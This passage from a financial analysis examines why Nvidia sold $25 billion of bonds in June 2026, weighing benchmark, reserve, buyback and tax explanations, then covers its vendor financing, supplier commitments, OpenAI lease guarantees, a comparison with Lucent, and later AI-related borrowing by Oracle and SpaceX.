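The desire for a benchmark explains the total less well. Nvidia could probably have created a usable benchmark with seven tranches of $2 billion each, or $14 billion in all. A benchmark is also worth little to a company that doesn't plan to borrow again. If the benchmark lowered the interest rate on another $25 billion of bonds by 5 basis points, Nvidia would save $12.5 million a year, which would not by itself justify a sale of this size. So if the source was right, Nvidia probably expected to borrow more later. The much larger commercial paper limit it set in January also suggests this.

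### Why Nvidia stopped at $25 billion

Nvidia received as much as $85 billion of orders and could have borrowed more, but it wanted low spreads, according to Reuters' source. The source contrasted Nvidia with the hyperscalers borrowing to fund their AI investments.

The cap makes sense because every buyer of a tranche gets the same spread. Suppose Nvidia had wanted $35 billion and had to offer 5 basis points more on every bond to sell them all. The higher spread would have cost an extra $17.5 million a year, including $12.5 million to investors who were willing to lend the first $25 billion for less. That extra $17.5 million would have equaled 17.5 basis points on the additional $10 billion.

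A company creating a benchmark has another reason to care about its spread, since investors will use that spread as the starting point for later sales. The cap is also some evidence that Nvidia didn't urgently need the money. By contrast, Amazon, which was spending almost all of its operating cash flow on data centers, took $37 billion in March when investors offered it.

### The cost of holding the money

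Until Nvidia spends the money, it earns interest on it, but less than it pays. In the April quarter, Nvidia earned $540 million of interest on about $50 billion of cash and debt securities. Over a year, that is a return of

4 × $0.54 billion ÷ $50 billion ≈ 4.3%

The average coupon on the new notes is 4.83%. If Nvidia held all of the money and earned the same return on it, the yearly cost would be

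$25 billion × (4.83% − 4.32%) ≈ $130 million

Nvidia pays more interest on the bonds than it earns on the cash it holds, a gap bankers call negative carry. The gap equals about six hours of free cash flow at the April quarter's pace, so Nvidia can easily afford it.

The true cost is probably somewhat higher, because Nvidia has since moved its savings into safer investments that usually pay less. In January it held $15.5 billion of other companies' bonds. By 26 July it held none, and had $45.3 billion of US Treasuries, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Two-year Treasuries yielded 4.07% on the day of the sale. At that return, holding $25 billion costs about $190 million a year.

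Even if Nvidia had invested the money from each tranche in Treasuries of the same maturity, it would still have paid more interest than it earned. The difference is the spread on the bonds, which averages 42.5 basis points, or about $106 million a year.

Paying half a percent a year to hold borrowed money can still be sensible as insurance, because a company that waits until it needs money may have to borrow when lenders are frightened. Nvidia borrowed in such conditions in March 2020, early in the pandemic, when it sold ten-year notes at 2.85% while ten-year Treasuries yielded less than 1%. Its spread was around 200 basis points, four times what it paid in June 2026. On $25 billion, another 150 basis points would cost $375 million a year for the life of the bonds.

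Nvidia already had some insurance in its $50 billion of savings and its unused commercial paper program. But commercial paper comes due within months, and buyers can refuse to renew it in a crisis, when a company is most likely to need it. The new notes have an average maturity of 10.7 years, and lenders can't demand early repayment just because they become nervous.

### Room for buybacks, the dividend and stakes in AI companies

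One obvious explanation is that Nvidia borrowed to help pay for buybacks and dividends. Four weeks before the sale, its board approved $80 billion of buybacks and a 25-fold increase in the dividend. On 24 June, six days after the money arrived, Nvidia told shareholders in its *2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Questions & Answers* (2026) that it planned to return "50% or more of our free cash flow this year, next year, and beyond".

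Nvidia's free cash flow could cover its promise to give shareholders half of that cash, but not the promise and its purchases of stakes in other companies together. At the April quarter's pace, half of free cash flow is about $24 billion a quarter. Nvidia also spent between $26 billion and $27 billion on stakes that quarter, and another $2 billion on taxes on employees' share awards. The total is between $52 billion and $54 billion a quarter, compared with free cash flow of $48.6 billion. A $25 billion bond sale would cover a shortfall of that size for more than a year.

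Nvidia could also have found the money by drawing on its savings, buying back fewer shares, or making fewer investments. Selling bonds meant it didn't have to choose among these.

Nvidia's accounts for the following months support this explanation more strongly for the stakes than for the buybacks. Nvidia returned $26 billion to shareholders in the July quarter, $20 billion through buybacks and $6 billion through dividends, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). It had bought back $20.2 billion in the quarter before the sale, so the pace had hardly changed. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), which implies buybacks of about $22 billion after subtracting the dividend. Nvidia had approval to buy more, with $99.0 billion of approved buybacks left at the end of July (Nvidia, 2026).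 If it borrowed to buy back shares much faster, it had not done so by October, though it may have borrowed to avoid slowing down.

Nvidia's purchases of stakes in other companies put more pressure on its cash. In the six months to 26 July, it spent $42.4 billion on shares of other companies and returned about $46 billion to its own shareholders. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said those returns were 60% of free cash flow for the half-year, which implies free cash flow of about $77 billion. Together, the share purchases and shareholder returns came to about $88 billion, about $12 billion more than free cash flow. Nvidia raised $7.2 billion by selling shares it already held in other companies.

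Even after this spending, Nvidia's cash and debt securities rose from $50.3 billion in April to $56.6 billion by the end of July. Without the bonds, and with everything else the same, they would have fallen to about $32 billion. Nvidia could foresee much of the spending before it sold the bonds, because by the end of April it had already agreed to invest $27 billion in other companies by January, subject to conditions.

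Nvidia spent only $1.8 billion on its own buildings and equipment in the April quarter, so it didn't need to borrow for them. Axios took the sale as a sign that even the most cash-rich companies need investors to finance the AI buildout, which is closer to the truth if the buildout includes Nvidia's customers. Kress told analysts in August that the leading AI developers were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", and that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them. She called this "a small fraction of our expected free cash flow over the same period". The sum is also slightly more than Nvidia's free cash flow for the April quarter. Some of the companies Nvidia invests in can't borrow at rates close to its own, which are 20 to 65 basis points above the US government's.

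### Would borrowing to buy shares raise profit per share?

Companies sometimes borrow to buy back shares because profit is then divided among fewer shares. This raises profit per share only if the company's profit per dollar of share price is higher than its after-tax interest rate. Nvidia's profit per dollar of share price was slightly lower than that rate in 2026.

Buying back shares with the borrowed money would have left Nvidia's profit per share almost unchanged. Nvidia paid an average of about $209 for each share it bought back in the July quarter. At that price, $25 billion buys about 120 million shares, or 0.5% of the total. Nvidia's profit in the April quarter, excluding gains on its investments, was $45.5 billion. Over a full year, that is about $7.53 a share, or 3.6% of the share price. Interest on the new notes is 4.83%, or about 3.8% after tax relief at 21%, so it would have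 roughly offset the gain from having fewer shares.

Borrowing to buy back shares looks better if profits keep growing, because the interest is fixed and the repurchased shares are gone for good. But Nvidia would then be betting that its shares were underpriced, which is not the reason companies usually give for borrowing.

### Debt, shares and the average cost of capital

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, thought the bonds would lower Nvidia's average cost of capital. This is the return that a company has to offer all its investors, with shareholders and lenders each counted in proportion to the money they have in it:

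average cost = (share of equity × return shareholders expect) + (share of debt × interest rate × (1 − tax rate))

Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders because the company has to pay them first. Interest also reduces the company's taxable profit, while dividends and buybacks don't. Both of these make debt cheaper than equity, so a company with almost no debt seems to be paying too much for its funding.

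Nvidia had very little debt for its size. In 2021 its revenue was about $27 billion, according to the Miami Herald (2026), and it owed $12 billion after a bond sale that June. By fiscal 2026 its revenue had grown to $216 billion while its debt had fallen to $8.5 billion. Even after the 2026 sale, its $33.5 billion of debt was a much smaller share of revenue than its debt in 2021.

But $25 billion is too little to change Nvidia's average cost of capital much. At $209 a share, Nvidia's stock was worth about $5.1 trillion, so the sale raises debt from 0.17% of the company's total capital to 0.66%. If shareholders expect a return of 10% a year, the average cost of capital falls from about 9.99% to 9.96%. Bloomberg Intelligence was right about the direction, but Nvidia would have to borrow more than $400 billion to lower the average by half a percentage point.

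Even this small saving is partly an illusion. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, in a simplified world without taxes or bankruptcy costs, the mix of debt and equity makes no difference to what a company is worth. Take a company worth $100 that makes $10 a year. If it has no debt, its shareholders earn 10%. If it borrows $50 at 5% and pays the money out to shareholders, it owes $2.50 of interest, and the remaining $7.50 is a 15% return on shares now worth $50. The average is still

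(50% × 5%) + (50% × 15%) = 10%

Shareholders earn more with the debt because they take more risk. If profit falls to $4, they earn 4% without the debt but only 3% with it. If profit falls below $2.50, they make a loss with the debt. Shareholders demand a higher return for this extra risk, which cancels out the benefit of borrowing cheaply.

Taxes break the tie. Nvidia can deduct its interest from its taxable profit, and at the federal rate of 21%, a year's interest on the new notes saves

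$1.21 billion × 21% ≈ $254 million

US law limits how much interest a company can deduct, generally to its interest income plus 30% of a measure of its profit. Nvidia is well below this limit because it earns more interest than it pays. If Nvidia spent the whole $25 billion on its own shares, the 1% federal tax on buybacks would cancel out about one year's tax savings from deducting the bonds' interest.

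The tax deduction for interest is a poor reason for a company to borrow while holding a lot of cash, though, because the interest it earns on the cash is taxable. If Nvidia spends $25 billion of its cash, it gives up a return of about 4.3%, or 3.4% after tax. If it borrows the money instead, it pays 4.83%, or 3.8% after tax. Borrowing costs about $100 million a year more, even with the deduction. A company gets the tax advantage of debt only if it also runs down its savings, and in July Nvidia still had $23 billion more in cash and debt securities than it owed.

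Borrowing reduces a company's taxes, but companies don't borrow as much as they can because heavy debts can make them lose customers, staff and suppliers long before they default. Under the usual account, the trade-off theory, a company should borrow until the risk of such trouble outweighs the tax saving. Nvidia's debt is far below any plausible estimate of that point, so the theory implies that it should borrow much more. Many profitable technology companies also have far less debt than the theory implies they should, which suggests that it leaves out something important.

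Another theory better matches what companies do. Stewart Myers, a finance professor at MIT, argued in 1984 that companies prefer to use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell new shares only as a last resort. They do so partly because outside investors suspect that a company selling shares thinks they are overpriced. Although Nvidia seems to have broken this order by borrowing while it had $50 billion, the theory also gives companies a reason to build up reserves while investors are confident in them, so that they don't have to turn down a good investment later. That reason fits Nvidia in June 2026 better than a search for cheaper capital does.

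### Apple's bond sale of 2013

Before Nvidia, Apple had also surprised people by borrowing while it held about $145 billion of cash and securities. On 30 April 2013 it sold $17 billion of bonds, then the largest sale ever by a company other than a bank. A week earlier, it had promised to return $100 billion to shareholders by the end of 2015.

Apple had a good reason that Nvidia lacks. About $102 billion of its money belonged to subsidiaries abroad, and the United States taxed foreign profits at up to 35% when a company brought them home, less a credit for foreign taxes it had already paid. Apple had paid little tax on much of this money. To pay shareholders $17 billion from profits that no country had taxed, it would have had to bring home

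$17 billion ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ $26.2 billion

and pay about $9.2 billion of it in tax. The interest on the bonds was only about $0.3 billion a year. Apple could have paid that for thirty years before it had spent as much as the tax bill.

Congress removed most of this advantage in 2017. That year's tax law imposed a one-time tax on companies' past foreign profits, at 15.5% for profits held as cash, whether or not they brought the money home. Since then, companies have generally been able to bring home their foreign subsidiaries' profits without further federal income tax. The law also cut the corporate tax rate to 21%, which made the interest deduction less valuable. At the old rate, Nvidia would have saved about $423 million a year in tax on the new notes instead of $254 million.

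Some obstacles to bringing foreign cash home remain, such as foreign taxes on dividends that subsidiaries pay to their parent. They might explain why a company leaves some money abroad, but they are much too small to explain a $25 billion bond sale.

Apple was also more open about its plans. It told investors it would borrow to help fund shareholder returns, and its prospectus listed buybacks and dividends among the uses of the money. Nvidia did the same in 2016, but in 2026 the only specific use it named was refinancing notes. The bonds could still have been connected to buybacks, since "general corporate purposes" includes them.

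Apple kept borrowing after the tax law changed, so avoiding tax was not the only reason for a rich company to borrow. In February 2021 it sold another $14 billion of bonds, though it had almost $200 billion of cash and securities and could use its foreign profits freely. But Apple was then paying less than 2% on ten-year bonds. Nvidia paid almost 5% in June 2026, even though the spread was low, so it can't have been taking advantage of unusually low interest rates.

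### Which explanations fit best

The evidence best supports two complementary explanations. A wish to create a benchmark explains the structure of the sale, which had seven standard maturities of similar size and a cap to protect the spread. The amount makes more sense as a way to gain room to spend, because Nvidia's investments in other companies and payments to shareholders together exceeded its free cash flow, and it also wanted to keep a large reserve. Only one unnamed source has given the benchmark as the main reason, and that source may have preferred it to an explanation that made Nvidia sound like the hyperscalers.

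Lower capital costs and tax savings were at most a small bonus, and refinancing was a small part of the plan.

Nobody can tell what the bond money paid for by tracing it, because a dollar from a lender is no different from a dollar from a customer once Nvidia has both. Nvidia paid its first $6 billion dividend on 26 June, eight days after it received $24.9 billion from the bonds. Its bank balance would be the same whether we say that lenders paid for the dividend, that chip sales paid for it and the bond money bought stakes in AI companies, or that the bond money is still in Treasuries. The useful comparison is with what Nvidia would have done without borrowing, which only its managers and directors are in a position to know.

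## Where Nvidia's money went, July to October 2026

Nvidia's free cash flow fell from $48.6 billion to $21.3 billion in the quarter when it sold the bonds, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. It returned $26 billion to shareholders that quarter, so it was spending more than it generated even before it bought stakes in other companies, but its savings still grew because of the bonds.

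Nvidia's business kept growing quickly. The table covers the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, in billions of dollars. The October figures come from the results Nvidia released on 17 November, except for the supply commitments, which come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

| | Quarter to 26 April | Quarter to 26 July | Quarter to 25 October |
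|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81.6 | 96.2 | 115.8 |
| Net profit | 58.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Buybacks | 20.2 | 19.7 | About 22 |
| Dividends | 0.2 | 6.0 | About 6 |
| Supply commitments at the end | 119 | 279 | 390 |

### Why free cash flow fell

Nvidia's profit rose in the July quarter, but its customers took longer to pay. They owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July, up from $40.7 billion in April, and the average time to collect a bill rose from 45 days to 60. Revenue of $96.2 billion over 91 days is about $1.06 billion a day, so the longer wait tied up

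15 × $1.06 billion ≈ $16 billion

Nvidia said it had given certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders. The terms range from 90 days to a year, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). Such customers are very likely to pay, so most of this cash should arrive later.

Taxes and inventories took more cash in the July quarter. Two federal tax payments fell due, after none in the April quarter, and inventories grew by $5.8 billion as Nvidia prepared to ship Vera Rubin, its new generation of AI systems. This made the April quarter look better than usual and the July quarter look worse, so their average, about $35 billion a quarter, is a fairer guide than either.

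Nvidia's free cash flow for the half-year was $69.9 billion, and shareholder returns were about 65% of that. Chief financial officer Colette Kress put the share at 60%, which would imply free cash flow of $77 billion. Shareholder returns and purchases of stakes in other companies together exceeded free cash flow by about $18 billion.

The next table shows where the cash went in the July quarter. Some figures are approximate because they come from subtracting the April quarter from the half-year accounts.

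| Cash in the quarter to 26 July 2026 | Billions |
|---|---|
| From operations | +$24.1 |
| From the June bond sale | +$24.9 |
| From selling stakes in other companies | About +$7 |
| From debt securities, after new purchases | About +$3 |
| Buybacks | −$19.7 |
| Stakes in other companies | About −$16 |
| Dividends | −$6.0 |
| Payment to Groq, a chip start-up, for a technology license | −$2.9 |
| Property, equipment and intangible assets | −$2.7 |
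| Taxes on employees' share awards | −$2.4 |
| Acquisitions and other | −$0.2 |
| **Change in cash** | **+$9.2** |

In its commentary, Nvidia attributes the rise in its savings to "higher free cash flow". This explains the rise from a year earlier, when free cash flow was $13.5 billion, but not the rise since April, because free cash flow had fallen by $27 billion and the bonds had brought in $25 billion.

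### The debt that remains

At the end of July, Nvidia owed $33.5 billion on fourteen notes and had still issued no commercial paper. The $1 billion note from 2016 came due on 16 September. Nvidia almost certainly repaid it on time, as it had $22.4 billion in cash in July and missing the payment would have been a default. That leaves $32.5 billion of debt, unless Nvidia has borrowed more since July.

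Interest on that amount is about $355 million a quarter. Nvidia earned $496 million of interest in the July quarter, so its savings still brought in more than its debt cost.

The market value of all Nvidia's notes was $31.4 billion at the end of July, $2.1 billion less than the company owed. In April, before the new notes existed, the old ones were already worth less than Nvidia owed on them, by roughly half that amount. The new notes had therefore probably lost 3% or 4% of their value in less than six weeks. Spreads widened slightly in their first days, but that explains only part of the loss, so Treasury yields had probably risen too.

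### Stakes worth $99 billion

Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth $40.0 billion in January and $98.9 billion in July. Purchases explain most of the increase, and gains on stakes that Nvidia held explain much of the rest. In billions of dollars,

40.0 + 42.4 (purchases) + 23.7 (gains) − 7.2 (sales) = 98.9

The gains made up 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit for the half-year. Nvidia also publishes a profit figure that excludes them, which is a better measure of how the chip business is doing. That figure was $99.5 billion for the half-year, compared with $118.0 billion with the gains included.

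About half of the $98.9 billion was in listed companies, and the rest was in private companies and infrastructure funds. Short-term lock-ups covered $36.9 billion of the listed holdings, so Nvidia could not have raised much cash from them quickly. Nvidia had agreed to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions, and expected to pay $18 billion of that by January 2027.

### A larger buyback approval and Hugging Face

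In September Nvidia's board approved another $150 billion of buybacks. At the end of October Nvidia had $227.3 billion of approved buybacks left, enough for about two and a half years at the October quarter's pace. The new approval had not yet led to much larger payouts. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, about $2 billion more than in the July quarter.

Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, probably because it wants people to run open-source models on its chips. In its July report, Nvidia says that these models encourage people to use its chips, and warns that demand for its products could fall if people run them mainly on competitors' systems. Nvidia will pay any cash for Hugging Face after October.

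### Supply commitments reach $390 billion

Nvidia's promises to its suppliers have grown much faster than its debt. Fortune (2026) reported that they rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026. By October 2026 they had reached $390 billion, almost eight times what they were a year earlier and about twelve times what Nvidia owed on its notes.

The total Nvidia was due to pay rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the July quarter, mainly because of orders for memory chips, which AI systems use in large quantities. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion after that.

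The $390 billion in commitments equals more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate, when those costs were 25.2% of revenue, or about $29 billion. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71% to 72%, which implies costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover a little over two and a half years of production.

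Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or change some of the agreements before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay to do so. In the April quarter of 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips, which it had designed for China and couldn't sell there after the US government restricted their export. A similar problem with a tenth of its current commitments would cost Nvidia up to $39 billion, more than it owes on all its bonds.

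Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That figure probably excludes Nvidia's guarantees, because its commitments without guarantees were $422 billion in July, and the $111 billion rise in supply commitments alone would bring them to $533 billion.

### How vendor financing works

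Nvidia also helps customers buy its chips through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. An invented example shows why this practice worries people.

1. Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer and receives shares.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on renting computing power from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company spends the $10 billion on Nvidia's systems.
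4. Nvidia books $10 billion of revenue. The systems cost it $2.5 billion to make, so it books $7.5 billion of gross profit.
5. Other investors then buy shares in the developer at a price 50% higher. Nvidia raises the value of its stake to $15 billion and books a $5 billion gain.

Nvidia has now reported $12.5 billion of profit before tax and other costs, but it has $2.5 billion less cash than when it started. It paid $10 billion for the shares and $2.5 billion for the systems, and received $10 billion back.

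If the developer thrives, the profit turns out to be real and Nvidia can sell its shares. If the developer fails, Nvidia writes off the $15 billion stake and is left with a total loss of $2.5 billion, the cost of the systems it in effect gave away. That cash loss is modest, and the larger danger is that the revenue and profit led investors and Nvidia's planners to expect demand that never existed, and that Nvidia ordered parts to meet it.

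In practice, developers also spend money on staff and on other companies' chips, and many would have bought from Nvidia without its help. Some of Nvidia's stakes are probably in companies that buy few of its chips. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on stakes and had $177.8 billion of revenue. Even if all the money it invested in that period had come back as orders, that money could have accounted for at most about 24% of its revenue.

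A guarantee lets Nvidia support a sale without paying anything at first. If Nvidia guarantees a young company's rent, lenders may finance a data center they would otherwise have refused. The landlord builds the data center, the tenant fills it with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia books the sale. Nvidia classes its older guarantees as credit derivatives in its accounts. These guarantees work much like credit default swaps, with Nvidia as the seller of protection.

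In the July quarter Nvidia introduced another arrangement for neoclouds, smaller firms that rent out computing power for AI. A neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to rent some of the capacity, typically for six years. Nvidia books the sale at the start, before it bears any cost from the commitment. If the neocloud finds customers who will pay more, it can take the capacity back and rent it to them. Nvidia's commitment then shrinks, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue. If no such customers appear, Nvidia keeps paying for computing power it may not need.

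Longer payment terms are also a loan from supplier to customer. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, argues that Nvidia extended them to finance customers other than the hyperscalers. Purchases by those customers grew by 25% in the July quarter, compared with 13% for the hyperscalers. But Nvidia says the longer terms went to investment-grade customers, and most AI start-ups don't have investment-grade ratings, so the rise in unpaid bills is weak evidence that Nvidia was financing start-ups.

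### What Nvidia promised and what it paid

Press reports often give a deal's maximum size, which can be far more than Nvidia has paid. The best-known case is the $100 billion plan for OpenAI, which was already in doubt by February 2026.

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Nvidia's money could come back to it, since Azure buys Nvidia's chips. But the two investments total at most $15 billion, so Anthropic had to find at least half of the $30 billion elsewhere.

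Fortune also lists investments by Nvidia of $6.6 billion in OpenAI and $6 billion in Elon Musk's xAI. Each figure is probably the total that the company raised in one funding round from many investors, including Nvidia.

In the notes to its accounts, Nvidia groups its stakes by type and doesn't give a figure for each company. The best total for AI developers is the nearly $50 billion Kress gave in August. The table compares that and Nvidia's other support with what it had announced or promised.

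| Form of support | Announced or promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in leading AI developers | $100 billion plan for OpenAI; up to $10 billion for Anthropic | Nearly $50 billion in all by August 2026 |
| Guarantees of OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Nothing by 25 October |
| Guarantees for other partners | About $13 billion in October | Nothing by 25 October |
| Agreements to rent from AI cloud companies | $36 billion in July | First large payments due in fiscal 2028 |
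| Leases that Nvidia expects to hand to others | $20 billion in July | Leases due to start in fiscal 2028 and 2029 |

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts the maximum for all of Nvidia's guarantees in October at $118 billion. Three months before the OpenAI deal, the maximum was about $3.5 billion.

Tunguz adds up $581 billion of supply commitments, guarantees, leases and stakes. The total indicates how much Nvidia now depends on AI spending, but it is a poor measure of what Nvidia owes because it combines shares Nvidia already owns, bills it expects to pay and guarantees it may never have to honor.

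### The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support OpenAI's leases at a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. The landlord is a group of companies affiliated with SB Energy. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, run for 20 years and start in nine phases, the first in fiscal 2029. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

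Nvidia's obligations for each phase begin once the phase is ready and its lease starts. Nvidia then has to pay only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and only for defined parts of the rent and power bills. The amount at risk rises as each phase opens and falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia can also choose to support about 3.8 more gigawatts.

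Nvidia estimates that each generation of its chips at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, that is at least $112 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the maximum it could have to pay under the guarantees. On this estimate, Nvidia would earn more than it lost even in a complete default, provided OpenAI had already filled the site with chips and paid for them.

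That condition is the weak point, because OpenAI is most likely to miss its rent when it also can't afford new chips. Nvidia could then face claims under the guarantees at a site that had brought in much less revenue than it expected. The phases limit Nvidia's potential losses, because it is not liable for buildings that never open.

### Lucent and the telephone companies

Critics often compare Nvidia with the companies that sold telephone and internet equipment around 2000. Lucent, then one of the largest, lent new telephone companies money to buy its equipment. Many of these borrowers had few customers and could not borrow enough from banks. By 2000 Lucent had agreed to provide about $8 billion of loans and guarantees, though it had not paid all of this out. These commitments equaled about 24% of its revenue that year, which was about $34 billion.

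Nvidia's commitments are larger even in proportion. Its guarantees of $118 billion, together with the July figures for cloud agreements, leases for others and promised investments, come to

118 + 36 + 20 + 25 = $199 billion

Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October was about $362 billion, so the ratio is 55%. That ratio excludes the stakes Nvidia has already paid for.

Relative to profit, Nvidia's commitments are much smaller than Lucent's were. Lucent made about $1.2 billion in its 2000 financial year, so its commitments equaled almost seven years of profit. Nvidia's equal about nine months of profit at its October pace. Nvidia also has much longer to absorb any losses, because the OpenAI guarantees run for decades, while Lucent's customers failed within a year or two.

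Lucent itself bore the losses on its loans. Winstar, a telephone company to which it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion, went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent set aside more than $2 billion that year for loans and bills that it didn't expect customers to pay. The collapse in orders hurt Lucent much more. It lost about $16 billion in its 2001 financial year, and its credit rating fell below investment grade. Lucent never defaulted, so investors who held its bonds to maturity were repaid, but those who sold earlier could lose heavily. Its shares fell by about 99% from their peak.

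Nvidia's shareholders would also take the first losses. If an AI developer fails, nobody has to repay Nvidia for its shares, whereas Lucent had a lender's claim. Nvidia had $229 billion of shareholders' equity in July to absorb losses, though $99 billion of that depended on the value of its stakes. Its noteholders are therefore well protected against the failure of a single customer. Lucent's history suggests that a general fall in orders is a greater risk to them, because it would reduce Nvidia's profits while its stakes lost value and its guarantees came due.

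### Nvidia's reply to the charge of circular financing

Investors were already asking in late 2025 whether such deals overstated demand for AI. Nvidia says the demand is real and its customers lack only the credit to meet it. Kress told analysts in August that Nvidia expected excellent returns from its investments and that "our risk is limited", according to Fortune (2026).

Kress also argued that Nvidia's systems are "fungible and durable", so if one customer cuts its plans, another can use the same equipment. In November, Kress, then also interim chief executive, explained the conditions on the guarantees and said Nvidia would stay selective about further financing (International Business Times, *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion*, 2026).

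Nvidia has also tried to shift more of the financing to others. In August it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors, who aim to provide more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The investors would decide for themselves which projects to fund. Nvidia might still promise limited support for the resale value of some equipment, which would leave it with part of the risk.

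The argument that another customer can use the chips is convincing when one company runs into trouble while others are short of computing power, as they were in 2026. It is much less convincing if many AI companies cut back at once, because few companies would then want the equipment.

Nvidia's customer list is a stronger defense. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the October quarter, and they can pay without Nvidia's help. Kress expects AI developers to provide only about a quarter of its business next year. But the two groups overlap more than these figures show, because hyperscalers buy some of their chips to rent to the same developers. For example, Anthropic's $30 billion of spending on Azure supports orders that Nvidia would count as Microsoft's.

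## AI borrowing in the second half of 2026

Nvidia's customers kept borrowing after June. Lenders charged the richest little more than before, but by autumn Oracle and SpaceX were paying more than 8% on some of their debt.

### Oracle returns to the bond market

In June Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion by May 2027 and expected to issue no more debt before the end of 2026. But on 2 November it filed plans to raise $20 billion from bonds and new shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). It had announced a new capital spending plan days earlier.

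Half of Oracle's money came from bonds. The banks offered them in six parts, due in two to twenty years, with an initial spread of about 360 basis points on the longest, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市* (2026). Even if the banks cut that by 60 basis points during the day, Oracle would still have paid five times the spread on Nvidia's twenty-year notes. In February, Oracle had paid a spread of 145 basis points on ten-year bonds.

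The spread was high partly because S&P was expected to rate the bonds BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many funds can't hold speculative-grade bonds, so a one-step downgrade could force them to sell at a loss. Lenders also had less reason than in February to rely on what Oracle said about its future borrowing.

Oracle's fixed-rate notes carry coupons of 7.000% to 8.650%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). At those rates, annual interest on $10 billion of debt is $700 million to $865 million, compared with $483 million at Nvidia's average coupon of 4.83%.

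Oracle raised the other half by selling 86.2 million new shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous trading day's closing price. At that closing price, it could have raised the same $10 billion with about 9.7 million fewer shares. Oracle's stock fell after it filed the plans. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, took the fall as a sign that investors were growing wary of debt taken on before AI brings in revenue.

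One advantage of the November sale for lenders was that Oracle sold the shares on the same day as the bonds, instead of planning to sell them later as it had in February.

The $20 billion is half of what Oracle planned in June, but the June plan was for a single financial year, while the November money supports investment through fiscal 2030. On 20 November Oracle said it had secured all the funding for its contract with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Part of that funding is vendor financing, which Oracle's suppliers provide.

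### SpaceX borrows another $40 billion

SpaceX raised $25 billion in its first bond sale on 23 June, in five parts due in five to thirty years. Its bankers had prepared to sell at least $20 billion, mainly to repay the company's bridge loan, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026). Stanciuc's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (2026) reports that the banks cut the spread on the thirty-year bonds by about 25 basis points during the day, to 175. The spread on Nvidia's thirty-year bonds, sold eight days earlier, was 65 basis points.

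In October SpaceX arranged a further $40 billion of private credit, which investment funds and other lenders provide directly instead of through a public bond sale. The most expensive part will cost up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% for the most expensive of the June bonds, according to *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026).

Hoffman's title attributes the whole gap to AI fears, which is probably too simple. Private lenders usually charge more because they can't easily sell their loans, and Treasury yields had also risen. Still, spreads on SpaceX's June bonds had widened by up to 66 basis points soon after the sale, which would account for almost a third of the 210 basis points.

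The October debt also changes SpaceX's finances more than the June bonds did, because the bonds mostly replaced a $20 billion loan. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of long-term debt in March, so if most of the $40 billion is new money, its debt has more than doubled.

| Borrowing | Amount | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia bonds, June | $25 billion | 5.625% |
| SpaceX bonds, June | $25 billion | 6.65% |
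| SpaceX private credit, October | $40 billion | Up to 8.75% |
| Oracle bonds, November | $10 billion | 8.65% |

### The hyperscalers' bond sales slow down

By late November, Amazon had sold $63 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 and Alphabet $45 billion, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade lending at the investment firm Invesco. Amazon had also borrowed the equivalent of about $36 billion in other currencies, and Alphabet about $35 billion. Subtracting the dollar sales that Aviva Investors had counted by 26 June from Brill's dollar totals gives the amount sold after that date. Brill's figure for Oracle excludes the November bonds, which the table includes.

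| Dollar bonds sold in 2026 | To 26 June | 27 June to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $37 billion | $26 billion |
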